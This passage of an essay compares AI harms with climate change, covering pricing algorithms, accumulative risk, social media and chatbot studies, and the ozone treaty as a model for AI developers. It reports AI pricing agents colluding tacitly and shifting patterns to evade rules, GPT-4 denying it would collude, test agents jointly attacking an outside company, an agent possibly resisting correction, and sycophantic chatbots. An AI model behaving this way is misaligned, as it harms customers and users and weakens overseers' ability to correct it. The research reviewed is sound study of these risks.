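AI has no equivalent of the price of an E-mini. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that tests can reveal a dangerous capability but can't reliably rule one out, so they recommend large safety margins. Large margins mean more false alarms. The working group on circuit breakers rejected a 5% trigger because the industry had previously had trouble with triggers that were too low, and a false alarm there stops trading for 15 minutes. A company that had to halt AI development could lose months of work and its lead over competitors, so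 it would have a strong reason to dispute the test results, and regulators could not settle the dispute by pointing to a price.

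## Pricing algorithms: systems that learn and respond

Unlike carbon dioxide, a program that learns from experience can change its behaviour when the rules change, and not always in the way the rule-makers wanted. The production web is a fictional scenario that depends on this difference. Pricing software is a real case in which economists can measure the harm.

Sellers use pricing software because it saves staff time and reacts quickly to costs and competitors. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) cites a study of more than 1,600 best-selling items on Amazon, which found that over a third of the vendors had automated their prices by 2015. At about that time, according to *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing* (2026), researchers began to discuss "algorithmic collusion", in which independent programs learn to keep prices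 above the competitive level. Sellers who agreed to do this would be breaking the law in most countries, but programs might do it without communicating.

### Why a price cut may not pay

Imagine two shops that sell similar goods to about 100 potential customers a day. Each item costs the shop $1. The profits below come from the demand formula in Calvano and colleagues' simulations, scaled up to that many customers.

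| Prices | Shop A's daily profit | Shop B's daily profit |
|---|---|---|
| Both charge $1.47 | $22 | $22 |
| Both charge $1.92 | $34 | $34 |
| A cuts to $1.66, B stays at $1.92 | $41 | $20 |
| A stays at $1.66, B answers with $1.55 | $23 | $30 |

The competitive price is $1.47, because neither shop can then gain by changing its price alone. The shops' combined earnings are highest when both charge $1.92. From there, shop A could make an extra $7 in a day by cutting its price, but B would then do better to cut its price too, earning $30 instead of $20. If both shops went back to $1.92 on the third day, A would have earned $64 over the first two days instead of $68. A shop that looks ahead and expects a quick response therefore keeps its price at $1.92.

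Calvano and colleagues tested whether simple programs could learn this by trial and error. They used Q-learning, a method in which a program keeps a table of scores, with one score for each price it could charge after each pair of prices the sellers charged last time. After every period it updates the score of the price it has just charged:

new score = (1 − α) × old score + α × (profit + δ × best score available next)

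Here α is the weight the program gives to new experience, and δ, 0.95 in the main simulations, is the weight it gives to later profit. The program starts by choosing prices at random and increasingly picks the one with the highest score. Because later profit counts, a price war that follows a price cut lowers the cut's score. If δ were zero, the score would reflect only the $41.

### What the simulated sellers learned

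Pairs of programs played until neither had changed its strategy for 100,000 periods. By then they had captured 70% to 90% of the extra profit a monopoly would earn compared with competing sellers. At 85%, each shop in the example would make about $32 a day. The share was 64% with three sellers and 56% with four.

High prices alone do not prove collusion, because the programs may have failed to learn how to compete. Calvano and colleagues note that an earlier simulation had produced high prices even between programs with no memory, which could not have punished a rival for cutting its price. So they forced one program to cut its price for a single period and watched the other. The other usually cut its price too, and in most cases prices returned to their old level within five to seven periods. The forced cut lost money more than 95% of the time. When the researchers removed the programs'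 memory, or gave later profit much less weight, prices came close to the competitive level. This is good evidence that retaliation kept prices high.

It is much weaker evidence about real shops, because with typical settings the programs needed an average of 850,000 periods to settle down. That would take about 19 months if shops changed their prices every minute, and 97 years if they changed them every hour. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) mentions as a further barrier that competitors may be able to exploit such programs.

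Calvano and colleagues answer part of this criticism. Profits began to rise long before the programs had finished learning, and firms could train their software before using it. But when trained programs were paired with new partners, their share of the extra profit fell from 85% to about 20%. It recovered in less than a tenth of the original learning time, though not completely. The simulated market was also easy to interpret. In a real one, a rival may cut its price because it has found a cheaper supplier, and a program that responded to this as an attack could start a needless price war.

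### Petrol stations in Germany

In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) looked for the effect in a real market. Pricing software became widely available to German petrol stations in 2017, and Germany makes stations disclose their prices. No public record showed which stations had bought the software, so the researchers had to infer this.

Clark and Ershov (2023), two of the researchers, explain the method in a separate article. They looked for sudden changes in four aspects of a station's pricing: how often its price changed in a day, how fast it reacted to competitors, how strongly it responded to the oil price, and how strongly it responded to the local weather. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these changed within four weeks. About 20% of stations qualified, and most of the changes came in the summer of 2017.

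Simply comparing adopters with other stations could mislead, because a station might buy the software when its business was already changing. The researchers therefore used the share of a brand's stations that had adopted it as a stand-in for encouragement from head office, which should depend less on conditions at any one station. They estimated that adoption raised margins, the gap between price and cost, by roughly 15%.

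The pattern across markets suggests weaker competition. Stations with no local competitor gained nothing from the software, according to Assad and colleagues. Where two or three stations competed, margins rose only if all of them adopted it. The increase was then almost 40% compared with markets where none had, enough to raise a margin of 8 cents a litre to about 11 cents. Stations in these markets also became more likely to match a competitor's price cut immediately, but no more likely to follow a price rise.

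The size of these increases is less certain than the pattern. Assad's earlier working paper put them at 9% overall and 28% where there were only two stations and both adopted pricing algorithms. Nobody outside the companies knows whether neighbouring stations used the same product, and Clark and Ershov say they know of no direct evidence that any fuel brand or software firm behaved anticompetitively. The effect also may not appear everywhere. In Sweden, the few stations that used AI pricing between 2021 and 2023 had slightly lower margins on average, although they charged relatively more during the afternoon rush.

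### Pricing agents that need no training

Large language models learn from vast amounts of text and can follow written instructions, so they don't need hundreds of thousands of practice rounds. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, put two such models in nearly the same market that Calvano and colleagues had used. Each model received its costs, the recent prices and its own sales and profits, and wrote notes to itself between rounds. The researchers instructed each model to maximise long-run profit and did not suggest cooperating with the other seller. The models could communicate only through prices.

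Within 300 rounds the agents, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4, were charging more than the competitive price. How much more depended on a few lines of their instructions. Agents whose instructions repeated that they should do nothing to undermine profitability earned close to monopoly profits. Those told that a seller who undercuts its competitor will usually sell more set lower prices, though still above the competitive level.

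Some agents' notes suggested they were trying to avoid a price war. A model's stated reasons can be a poor guide to what it does, so Fish and colleagues tested whether the notes affected prices. They reset the simulation to an earlier round, replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and let it set its price again. It charged about four cents more on average, on the scale of the two-shop example. Sentences about undercutting lowered the price by nearly as much.

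In February 2026 the researchers repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2, a much more capable model, using the instructions that had produced the higher prices. Its prices still averaged $1.79, above the competitive price of $1.47 but below the monopoly price of $1.92. Profits were a little under halfway between the competitive and monopoly levels.

In other experiments, agents reached the same result in different ways. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), agents that sold several products divided the market between them. Fish and colleagues mention a 2026 experiment by the company Andon Labs in which language models could communicate and did so to collude. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes work on a form of collusion in which platforms and sellers independently learn to exploit the biases of AI shopping agents. They could exploit a bias like the preference for the first offer in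 the Magentic Marketplace experiment.

The old criticism about training time is therefore much weaker, but the one about special conditions still applies. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) notes that most studies pair identical or nearly identical agents. If one agent gives less weight to the future, it has more reason to cut its price, and high prices become harder to sustain. Fish and colleagues found something similar when they paired agents with different instructions. Both agents still charged more than the competitive price, but the one whose instructions mentioned undercutting earned more, so a merchant might have a selfish reason to choose the more aggressive instructions.

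Companies have only recently begun to let language models set prices, so researchers have little data from real markets. Fish and colleagues name Delta and Virgin Atlantic among the airlines that have adopted pricing tools based on generative AI. It is too early to conclude that fares have risen as a result.

### Whom the law holds responsible

Competition law mostly targets agreements between companies. Clark and Ershov explain that if separate pricing programs arrive at high prices without communicating, a company that uses such a program breaks no competition law in most countries. Shopkeepers have always been free to check their competitors' prices, and the programs do this faster.

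The best-known American case was legally easier because the sellers shared a supplier. RealPage, a Texas company, sells software that recommends rents to landlords. In late 2022 and early 2023, renters sued RealPage and about 50 of the largest apartment owners and operators (Strupp, 2026, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*). The renters alleged that the companies had exchanged confidential information about rents and leases and conspired to raise prices. Economists call such an arrangement hub-and-spoke collusion, with the software as the hub and its customers as the spokes.

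The US Department of Justice brought its own case against RealPage in 2024, and a federal judge in North Carolina approved their settlement in May 2026, according to *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit* (Dixon, 2026). WSOC-TV's *RealPage settles with DOJ over rent pricing scheme; NC case still active* reports that RealPage must stop using confidential, non-public data to help landlords set rents, but did not have to admit wrongdoing. Greystar, one of the largest landlords, also settled, paying $7 million to a group of states, and two other landlords agreed to pay the District of Columbia $9.3 million, according to Law360's *DC Inks $9.3M Deals With 2 More Landlords In RealPage Case*.

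On 15 October 2026 a federal court in Tennessee approved settlements of nearly $360 million in the renters' lawsuit. They cover people who rented homes between October 2018 and November 2025 in buildings licensed to use the software. The renters' law firms, Scott+Scott, Robins Kaplan and Hausfeld (2026), said the defendants denied all wrongdoing. The companies that sold and used the software have paid, but the lawsuit ended without a ruling on whether they fixed rents.

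New legislation follows the same approach. A New York law that took effect in December 2025 forbids landlords to knowingly or recklessly set rents with software that recommends prices using data pooled from several owners. Because the law covers recklessness, one of the grades of culpability in the first section, it applies to a landlord who never set out to collude but ignored an obvious risk. California's AB 325, in force since January 2026, covers any industry. It prohibits using a shared pricing algorithm as part of an anticompetitive agreement, or coercing someone into adopting the price such an algorithm recommends.

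Neither law clearly applies to the sellers in Fish and colleagues' experiment, who share no confidential data and make no agreement. A careful merchant might ask the model whether it would collude. When Fish and colleagues asked GPT-4, it answered that it would not. Several merchants could trust such an answer and overcharge their customers without any of them intending to.

Someone may still be responsible. Fish and colleagues quote Daniel Glad, a senior official at the Department of Justice, who said in 2026 that "'The model did it' is not compliance". When a company has read the research, leaving its pricing agent unmonitored is closer to recklessness than to accident. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026) cites a proposal to certify AI agents before they may make decisions in markets, which could make the company's duty explicit.

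### When the source of harm can adapt

A regulator cannot assume that a learning system will keep behaving as it did when the rule was written. Suppose an authority tried to detect collusion by looking for sellers that always charge identical prices. In Calvano and colleagues' main simulation, only a little over a quarter of the sessions ended with such prices. In the rest, the programs settled on unequal prices, or on price cycles that repeated every few periods, and still made large profits. If the authority fined sellers for identical prices, the fines would lower the scores the programs give those prices, and the programs would move to other patterns, evading the rule without any person or program having planned it.

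Instructions can also fail to have the expected effect. In theory, sellers who care less about the future should compete harder. But when Fish and colleagues told their agents to prefer earlier profit to later profit, the average price fell only from $1.689 to $1.685, and the agents' notes became 1.7 times as likely to mention price wars. Fish and colleagues speculate that mentioning the future, even to discount it, made the model focus on it more. They also suggest that models might learn collusive habits from published antitrust cases, in which case each prosecution would add to later models' training material.

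This resistance is weaker than the kind in the production web. A Q-learning program adjusts its prices to increase profit, but does nothing to stop its owner from deleting it. AI agents with wider abilities could do more. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents under test jointly attacked an outside company. If an agent had something to gain by staying in operation, it might treat an attempt to correct it as another obstacle. The climate comparison understates this risk because in it the source of the harm is passive.

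In another respect the comparison is too pessimistic. People can retrain a program, rewrite its instructions or switch it off, which they can't do with the atmosphere. A shop that turns off its pricing software can lower its prices the same afternoon. Removing the memory from Calvano and colleagues' programs was enough to restore near-competitive prices. Investigators can also study software in ways they could never study a cartel of human managers. Calvano and colleagues suggest that courts could obtain a company's pricing algorithm and run it in a replica of its market to see how it responds to a price cut.

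Sellers generally don't want the correction. Competition is a collective action problem for them, and software that keeps prices high solves it at their customers' expense. The pressure for correction therefore has to come from the customers, who are in the same position as the bystanders in the first section, or from courts and legislators, as it did in the RealPage case.

A single seller could still make a large difference in a small market. Margins at German stations with one or two competitors rose only where every station had adopted the software, which suggests that one owner's refusal might have kept prices down. No single driver or oil company has that much influence over the climate. But an owner who refused would have given up a share of the higher margins, and would probably never have known how much customers at nearby stations had saved.

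## Social media and the accumulation of smaller AI harms

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2024), a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that harms people could survive one at a time might still end in an existential catastrophe if enough of them weakened the same society. Kasirzadeh contrasts this "accumulative" hypothesis with the usual "decisive" one, in which a superintelligent system abruptly destroys or disempowers humanity. Toby Ord, for example, describes an existential catastrophe as "a single decisive event".

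On the accumulative hypothesis, smaller disruptions build up over time and gradually weaken society's resilience, until a triggering event causes a collapse from which it cannot recover. Kasirzadeh compares this to greenhouse gases, because each emission seems minor but together they can change the climate irreversibly. She divides the process into four stages:

1. **Perturbation.** Something small goes wrong in one place, such as a bug in one AI model.
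2. **Spread.** The disturbance reaches other systems that depend on the first.
3. **Cascade.** The effects grow as systems build on one another's errors, or as a disturbance circulates and returns larger.
4. **Transition.** The whole system passes a tipping point.

The flash crash of 2010 went through the first three stages in minutes, but there was no lasting transition, since share prices soon recovered.

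### The perfect storm of 2040

Kasirzadeh illustrates all four stages with a thought experiment called "the perfect storm MISTER". MISTER stands for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and the erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement.

By 2040 in this scenario, AI assistants run much of daily life. Forged videos and personalised propaganda have made rational public debate nearly impossible. Criminals break into home networks through internet-connected mirrors and refrigerators, and private laboratories use AI to develop deadlier pathogens. Democracies watch their citizens almost as closely as authoritarian states do. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% of people own over 70% of the world's wealth. The world economy has split into American and Chinese blocs.

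Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once. Billions of people lose electricity, financial markets collapse, and riots break out. After years of disinformation, people are too divided to restore order. AI systems in hospitals and communication networks begin to fail. Governments are too busy with their own emergencies to help one another, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

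The weakest step is from there to a permanent collapse. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations have fallen without humanity dying out or losing its prospects for good. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and that COVID-19 spread from one region to disrupt economies everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that shocks travel quickly, but most of the disrupted economies recovered within a few years, so it gives little reason to think such shocks are irreversible.

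### How gradual pressure can cause a sudden change

Kasirzadeh mentions catastrophe theory, the mathematics of abrupt changes under gradual pressure, but considers it too technical to apply in her paper. One short equation is enough to illustrate the idea:

dx/dt = r + x − x³

Let *x* be the condition of a society, negative if it works and positive if it has broken down, and let *r* be the pressure on it. The left-hand side is the speed at which *x* changes, so the society can settle only where the right-hand side is zero. With no pressure, it can settle at −1 or 1. The right-hand side is also zero at *x* = 0, but the society won't stay there because the slightest push sends it toward −1 or 1, like a ball balanced on a hilltop between two valleys. Suppose the society starts at −1 and the pressure slowly rises, then falls.

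| Pressure *r* | Where *x* settles |
|---|---|
| 0 | −1.00 |
| 0.20 | −0.88 |
| 0.38 | −0.63 |
| Just above 0.385 | about 1.15 |
| Back down to 0.38 | 1.15 |
| Back down to 0 | 1.00 |
| Just below −0.385 | about −1.15 |

Raising the pressure from 0 to 0.38 shifts the society moderately, but a further increase of less than 0.01 makes it collapse. This happens because the society can settle only where the pressure *r* equals *x*³ − *x*. For negative *x*, *x*³ − *x* is at most about 0.385, which it reaches when *x* is about −0.58. Under any greater pressure, the society has no working state to settle in.

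Removing the pressure does not bring the old state back, an effect mathematicians call hysteresis. Someone would have to push about as hard in the opposite direction.

The equation also helps explain Kasirzadeh's trigger. With no pressure, a sudden shock would have to move *x* from −1 past 0 to cause a collapse. At a pressure of 0.38, the hilltop has moved to −0.52, and a shock of 0.11 is enough. The same blackout could therefore disrupt one society for a week but cause the collapse of another that looked only somewhat worse. After a shock too small to cause a collapse, the second society would also recover about ten times more slowly than the first. Researchers look for such slow recoveries in ecosystems as a sign that a tipping point may be close.

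All this assumes that the society has two stable states. If the equation were dx/dt = *r* − *x*, the society would settle at *x* = *r*, get worse in proportion to the pressure, and recover fully once the pressure was gone. Nobody knows which equation is closer to the truth for a society under pressure from AI. Warming, too, is nearly proportional to cumulative emissions, so MISTER is less like the general rise in temperature than like the climate's possible tipping points, such as a collapse of the Atlantic currents.

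### Harms without a common unit

Carbon dioxide emissions from cars and steelworks can be added together in tonnes, but no comparable unit exists for adding a forged video, a stolen password and a lost job. Economists could put a price on each, but the price would measure how bad the harm is, not how much closer it brings a society to collapse. In the equation, *r* is a single number, but nobody knows how to calculate it for the harms in MISTER.

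Some of the harms might offset others. People who have seen many forged videos may become harder to fool, though they may also stop believing real ones. Mass surveillance erodes trust and freedom, but it might also help the police catch people planning a cyberattack.

Kasirzadeh anticipates the objection that her model is too complex to predict anything. She answers that the complexity is an advantage because it directs attention to interactions that simpler stories leave out. She proposes a network of bodies that would each monitor one sector and share their findings, as financial regulators do. The network would be useful even without a common unit of measurement, since a power regulator, for example, can count blackouts. But it could not show how close society was to a tipping point, and she leaves finding those thresholds to later research.

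Several of the supposedly smaller harms also have villains. Propagandists intend to deceive, thieves intend to steal, and somebody plans the attack on the power grids. The collapse itself may be unintended, but many of the steps towards it are crimes. Without the attack on the grids, the power would have stayed on that night, although a society so fragile might have collapsed at the next shock.

Another reason bioterrorism fits the scenario badly is that a sufficiently deadly pathogen could be a decisive catastrophe by itself. Without deliberate wrongdoers, MISTER would have no pathogens, no trigger and much less propaganda. The lost jobs, unstable markets and dependence on faulty software would remain. These most resemble emissions, but they are a much less convincing route to the end of civilisation.

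### Social media as a precedent

Billions of people have used social media for years, so researchers can study its effects, whereas nobody can check a scenario set in 2040. In October 2026, three computer scientists at Arizona State University proposed social media as a guide to how AI might do harm gradually. Their paper, *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026), is about risk that develops through "the repetition, ordering, persistence, or feedback" of people's exchanges with AI. This is a narrower subject than Kasirzadeh's, and the risk does not have to end in collapse.

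They imagine someone who repeatedly asks an AI assistant whether a disagreement proves that other people can't be trusted. Each reply is sympathetic and plausible, but over many conversations the assistant keeps confirming the same story and learns which explanations the user accepts. A reviewer who read any one reply would find nothing wrong. Similarly, a social media feed can be one-sided even if every post in it is acceptable. Li and colleagues use the term "trajectory neglect" for underestimating such harms because safety work concentrates on vivid catastrophes and single outputs.

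They give three reasons why these harms are hard to detect. There may be no event to investigate, because a gradual loss of confidence or independence leaves no obvious trace. The cause is also hard to establish. If a user grows lonelier while talking to an assistant, the assistant may be making her lonely, or she may be using it because she already is. And averages can hide differences between people. Li and colleagues cite a study of adolescents in which social media use went with better moods for some, worse moods for others, and little change for the rest. But anyone who checks enough subgroups for harm will, by chance, find some that look harmed.

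AI assistants could have stronger effects than feeds. A feed mostly chooses among existing posts, whereas an assistant writes a new reply to the user's latest objection. It may remember earlier conversations, and the same assistant may advise on work, shopping and marriage. Li and colleagues present this as a hypothesis that evidence from social media cannot prove. They draw mainly on research into how feeds might influence people, such as a finding that users who receive approval for expressing moral outrage express more of it later. They do not discuss the large experiments that changed users' feeds and measured the effects.

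### What happened when researchers changed the feeds

Around the 2020 US presidential election, academics and Meta staff changed what consenting users saw on Facebook and Instagram. Meta could not block publication of the results. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment with 23,377 Facebook users. For three months, researchers reduced how much some of them saw from friends, pages and groups that shared their politics. Such posts made up 36% of what these users saw, compared with 54% in the control group.

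The change had no measurable effect on eight attitudes that the researchers had chosen in advance, including belief in false claims and affective polarisation (hostility towards the other political side). The researchers could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more. An effect of that size would move someone from the middle of the population to about the 55th percentile.

In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) replaced the ranked feeds on Facebook and Instagram with feeds that showed the newest posts first. People spent much less time on the platforms, so a company that was the only one to make this change could expect to lose attention to its competitors. But over three months the change did not significantly alter polarisation or political knowledge. In another experiment, researchers reduced the number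 of reshared posts and also found no effect on polarised opinions, according to *Opinion dynamics* (2025), a review of research on how opinions spread.

These results are strong evidence that adjusting people's feeds does not quickly make them less polarised, but weaker evidence that social media has done no harm. Three months is a short time for adults who may have used Facebook for a decade, and during an election people hear about politics from many other sources. The experiments also compared people in the same country. If feeds have changed how politicians and newspapers behave, both groups were exposed to the effects, and comparing them would not reveal those effects, just as one could not detect global warming by taking away one household's car and comparing the temperature above its roof with the temperature next door.

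*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024), by Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues, reports a later experiment on hostile posts instead of like-minded ones. It was published in *Science* in 2025. During the 2024 US campaign, the researchers reordered the X feeds of 1,256 consenting users for ten days, without the company's help. A language model identified posts expressing antidemocratic attitudes or hostility towards the other party. Some participants saw fewer of these posts and others saw more.

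Seeing fewer made people about 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party on a 100-point "feeling thermometer", and seeing more made them about 2.5 degrees colder. The researchers detected no difference in these effects between the parties. The changes are small, but the experiment lasted only ten days and did not establish whether they would fade or grow.

The two sets of results are compatible. If people's ratings on the thermometer have a standard deviation of around 20 points, a two-point change is 0.1 standard deviations, an effect too small for the Facebook experiment to rule out. Like-minded posts are also often harmless, because many come from friends and relatives and only about 7% of what the median Facebook user saw in 2020 concerned politics.

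*Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) summarises a seven-week experiment on X. People who switched from a chronological feed to the platform's ranked feed used X more, and their political opinions became more conservative. Switching the other way had no comparable effect, and neither switch altered affective polarisation. Users of the ranked feed had begun to follow conservative activists and kept following them after going back to the chronological feed.

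This is a modest, real example of hysteresis. It also suggests a limit to what Guess and colleagues could find, because turning an algorithm off may have no effect even if turning it on did. But finding no change after turning it off is not by itself evidence of harm. If it were, no experiment could show that a feed was safe. And only people who disagree with conservative opinions would consider a shift towards them a harm, whereas almost everyone agrees that a flooded house is a loss.

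*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) tested five ways of reordering feeds against a control group and measured ten outcomes, including mental health and support for partisan violence. It reports that platforms can reduce polarisation without losing engagement. If that holds up, polarisation is easier to fix than emissions, because a platform could act alone without losing users to rivals.

### What a record of the harm would look like

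By comparison, scientists have tracked the concentration of carbon dioxide in the air since 1958, when Charles David Keeling began measuring it on Mauna Loa, a volcano in Hawaii. It was then about 315 parts per million and is now more than 425. Carbon from fossil fuels also has a distinctive mix of isotopes, so scientists can tell that burning these fuels caused much of the rise. People still argued about how much warming would follow, but nobody could seriously deny that the gas was accumulating.

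The closest equivalent to climate data for social media is a set of surveys that have asked Americans since the 1970s how warmly they feel towards each party. Feelings towards the opposing party have become much colder, but the decline began long before Facebook existed. Social media, cable television and the parties themselves may each have accelerated it. No measurement can separate these causes the way carbon isotopes help identify carbon dioxide from fossil fuels.

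Researchers therefore have to choose between experiments, which can establish that a feed changes people but only over weeks and for one person at a time, and long-term surveys, which can follow a whole country but cannot isolate the cause. Climate scientists face part of this problem too, since they have only one Earth, but they can use physics to calculate what it would have been like without the emissions, whereas there is no comparable theory of society.

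### Chatbots over weeks and months

Research on heavy chatbot use is newer, but researchers ran controlled trials much sooner than they did for social media. These trials have produced attachment more easily than harm. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) adjusted a language model's internal activity to make five versions, ranging from cold and formal to very friendly. They had 2,028 British adults each talk to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

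On the first day, people found the friendlier models more engaging than the colder ones by 11 points out of 100, but by the twentieth conversation the difference was 4 points. Yet people with the friendlier models were sadder when conversations ended, and their sadness grew over the month. About 23% of all participants came to want the AI more while liking it less. Kirk and colleagues treat this pattern as a possible sign of dependency, and they estimated that one additional person would follow it for every 23 who used a friendlier model instead of a colder one.

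The friendlier models had no discernible effect on participants' loneliness, anxiety or general well-being. People who discussed personal problems ended the month in slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics. The difference was 0.06 standard deviations, half the size of the effects that the Facebook experiment could rule out.

The harm from flattery is clearer. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-week trial with 1,364 Americans, some of whom discussed personal matters with a sycophantic AI that readily agreed with them. At the end, this group rated their satisfaction with real-world social life at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for people whose AI was neutral, though they did not spend less time with others. In a separate test, 54.6% of people who tried three styles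 of AI preferred the sycophantic one, mostly because they felt it understood them.

The most worrying findings concern people who choose to use chatbots a great deal, but the cause is uncertain. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), by Fang and colleagues, assigned 981 people to different kinds of chatbot conversation for four weeks. The kind of conversation made no significant difference to loneliness, socialising or dependence, but people who chose to use the chatbot more fared worse on all three. The chatbot may have harmed them, or they may have turned to it because they were already struggling. The trial also cannot show whether people would have been better off without a chatbot, because everyone in it used one, as *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) notes.

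*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao et al., 2026) followed users of Character.AI, a service for talking to invented characters, for an average of a year. People who used it intensively at the start tended to continue, and those who continued reported lower well-being. They also spent less time with other people, which statistically accounted for most of the link between continued use and lower well-being.

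If chatbots displaced friends, we would expect this pattern, but lonely people turning to chatbots would produce a similar one. Zhang and colleagues measured chatbot use, time with others and well-being together in the second survey, so they can't tell which changed first. Only 439 of the 1,182 participants answered that survey, and those who left may have differed from those who stayed. The shorter randomised trial by Ibrahim and colleagues found no displacement, but its conversations took place every other day and were far less than heavy use.

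Even if the whole link were causal, it would be small. In Zhang and colleagues' figures, users whose chatbot use was one standard deviation more intensive spent 0.17 standard deviations less time with others, which was associated with about 0.02 standard deviations lower well-being. Li and colleagues argue that modest effects can matter when they persist or reach large populations. This is true of emissions, but it is unclear whether the average effect of chatbots is harmful or beneficial. Li and colleagues also cite studies in which AI companions temporarily reduced loneliness.

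The evidence about incentives is stronger than the evidence about harm. Kirk and colleagues scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that friendliness rose by almost one point a year on a ten-point scale. The researchers suggest that developers train models on people's reactions to short conversations, where a friendly manner is most attractive. If so, each company has a reason to offer a warmer assistant than its rivals, regardless of how it affects users over the following years.

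Li and colleagues propose that developers of AI advisers and companions study how users fare over long periods, and disclose how long they followed them. The companies already hold records of use that outside researchers can rarely see. But looking for harmful patterns may mean storing and analysing people's most intimate conversations, which Li and colleagues warn could itself become a form of surveillance.

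## Frontier AI developers and the ozone treaty: when competitors can agree to stop

Frontier AI developers describe a trap in which a company that slows down for safety falls behind companies that don't. Climate change suggests that such traps are very hard to escape. But under the 1987 Montreal Protocol, countries have stopped making almost all of the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, even though companies were profiting from them. Whether AI developers could agree to slow down depends partly on whether their problem is more like climate change or ozone depletion.

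### How the world gave up CFCs

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are stable, non-toxic gases that manufacturers once used in spray cans, refrigerators and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs drift up into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and releases chlorine. Chlorine destroys ozone without being used up, so one atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules. With less ozone, more ultraviolet light reaches the ground and causes skin cancer and cataracts.

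This was only a hypothesis at the time. DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, promised to stop making them if reputable evidence showed that they harmed health. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, but other uses grew. DuPont had begun looking for substitutes but largely gave up around 1980, because the alternatives cost more and no law required anyone to buy them.

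In May 1985, scientists at the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone above their station had fallen by more than a third. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, before scientists had established that CFCs caused this "ozone hole". The treaty first required industrialised countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. As the evidence grew stronger, governments turned the cut into a ban, which took effect in those countries in 1996. Poorer countries had until 2010 and received money from a common fund.

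Economic incentives made the ozone treaty easier to agree on. A small number of chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs, which brought in only about 2% of DuPont's revenue, and the same companies could hope to sell the substitutes. In *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein cited 1980s government estimates that the United States would gain about $1.4 trillion by cutting CFCs even if no other country did, mainly through fewer deaths from skin cancer, at a cost of $21 billion. On those estimates, the United States, the largest user of CFCs, did not face a collective action problem.

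Other countries had less to gain, and the treaty's trade rules mattered more to them. Members could not buy CFCs from countries outside the treaty, and later could not sell CFCs to those countries either. Members also stopped importing products that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators. A country that stayed out therefore lost customers each time another country joined, until joining was the better choice even for a government that did not care about ozone.

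Cheating on the treaty was possible but hard to hide. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC were rising, although countries claimed to have almost stopped making it. Air samples pointed to eastern China as a major source. After the Chinese government acted, emissions fell again within about two years.

According to the United Nations' 2022 scientific assessment, ozone is expected to return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic. The Antarctic recovery would come 92 years after Molina and Rowland's paper. Like warming, CFC damage arrives late and accumulates, so delay by itself does not make agreement impossible.

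The 2015 Paris Agreement deals with a far larger problem with much weaker tools. Fossil fuels provide most of the world's energy, and billions of people burn them. The treaty has no trade penalties, and its compliance committee must be "non-punitive". The nearest climate equivalent to Montreal's trade rules is a European Union charge, which importers have owed since January 2026, on the carbon emitted in making steel, cement and a few other goods.

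### A game with two developers

Frontier AI has few producers, as CFCs did, but AI is the whole business of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, rather than 2% of it. A simple game shows when such companies would want to slow down. Suppose two developers each choose to work carefully or fast, with the following profits and risks.

| Choices | Profit | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Both careful | 5 each | 0% |
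| One fast, one careful | 8 for the fast one, 2 for the careful one | 10% |
| Both fast | 5 each | 20% |

Each developer loses L in a catastrophe. Going fast earns a developer 3 more than being careful, whether its rival is careful (8 instead of 5) or fast (5 instead of 2). In both cases it also adds 10 percentage points to the risk of catastrophe, an expected loss of 0.1 × L for that developer. Whatever the rival does, going fast is therefore the better choice if L is below 30, and being careful is better if L is above 30.

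| Average result | L = 20 | L = 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Both careful | 5 each | 5 each |
| One fast, one careful | fast 6, careful 0 | fast 4, careful −2 |
| Both fast | 1 each | −3 each |

When L is 20, the developers are in the same trap as the hundred firms in the first section. Both go fast and get 1, although both would have got 5 if they had held back. When L is 40, a developer would hold back even if its rival went fast, because it would get −2 instead of −3.

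An emitter rarely bears the full harm of its own emissions, whereas a developer would share fully in an extinction. Having few developers also favors restraint, because each one adds more to the risk. If there were many, and each added only 0.2 percentage points for the same gain of 3, a developer's loss from extinction, L, would have to exceed 1,500 before restraint was in its interest.

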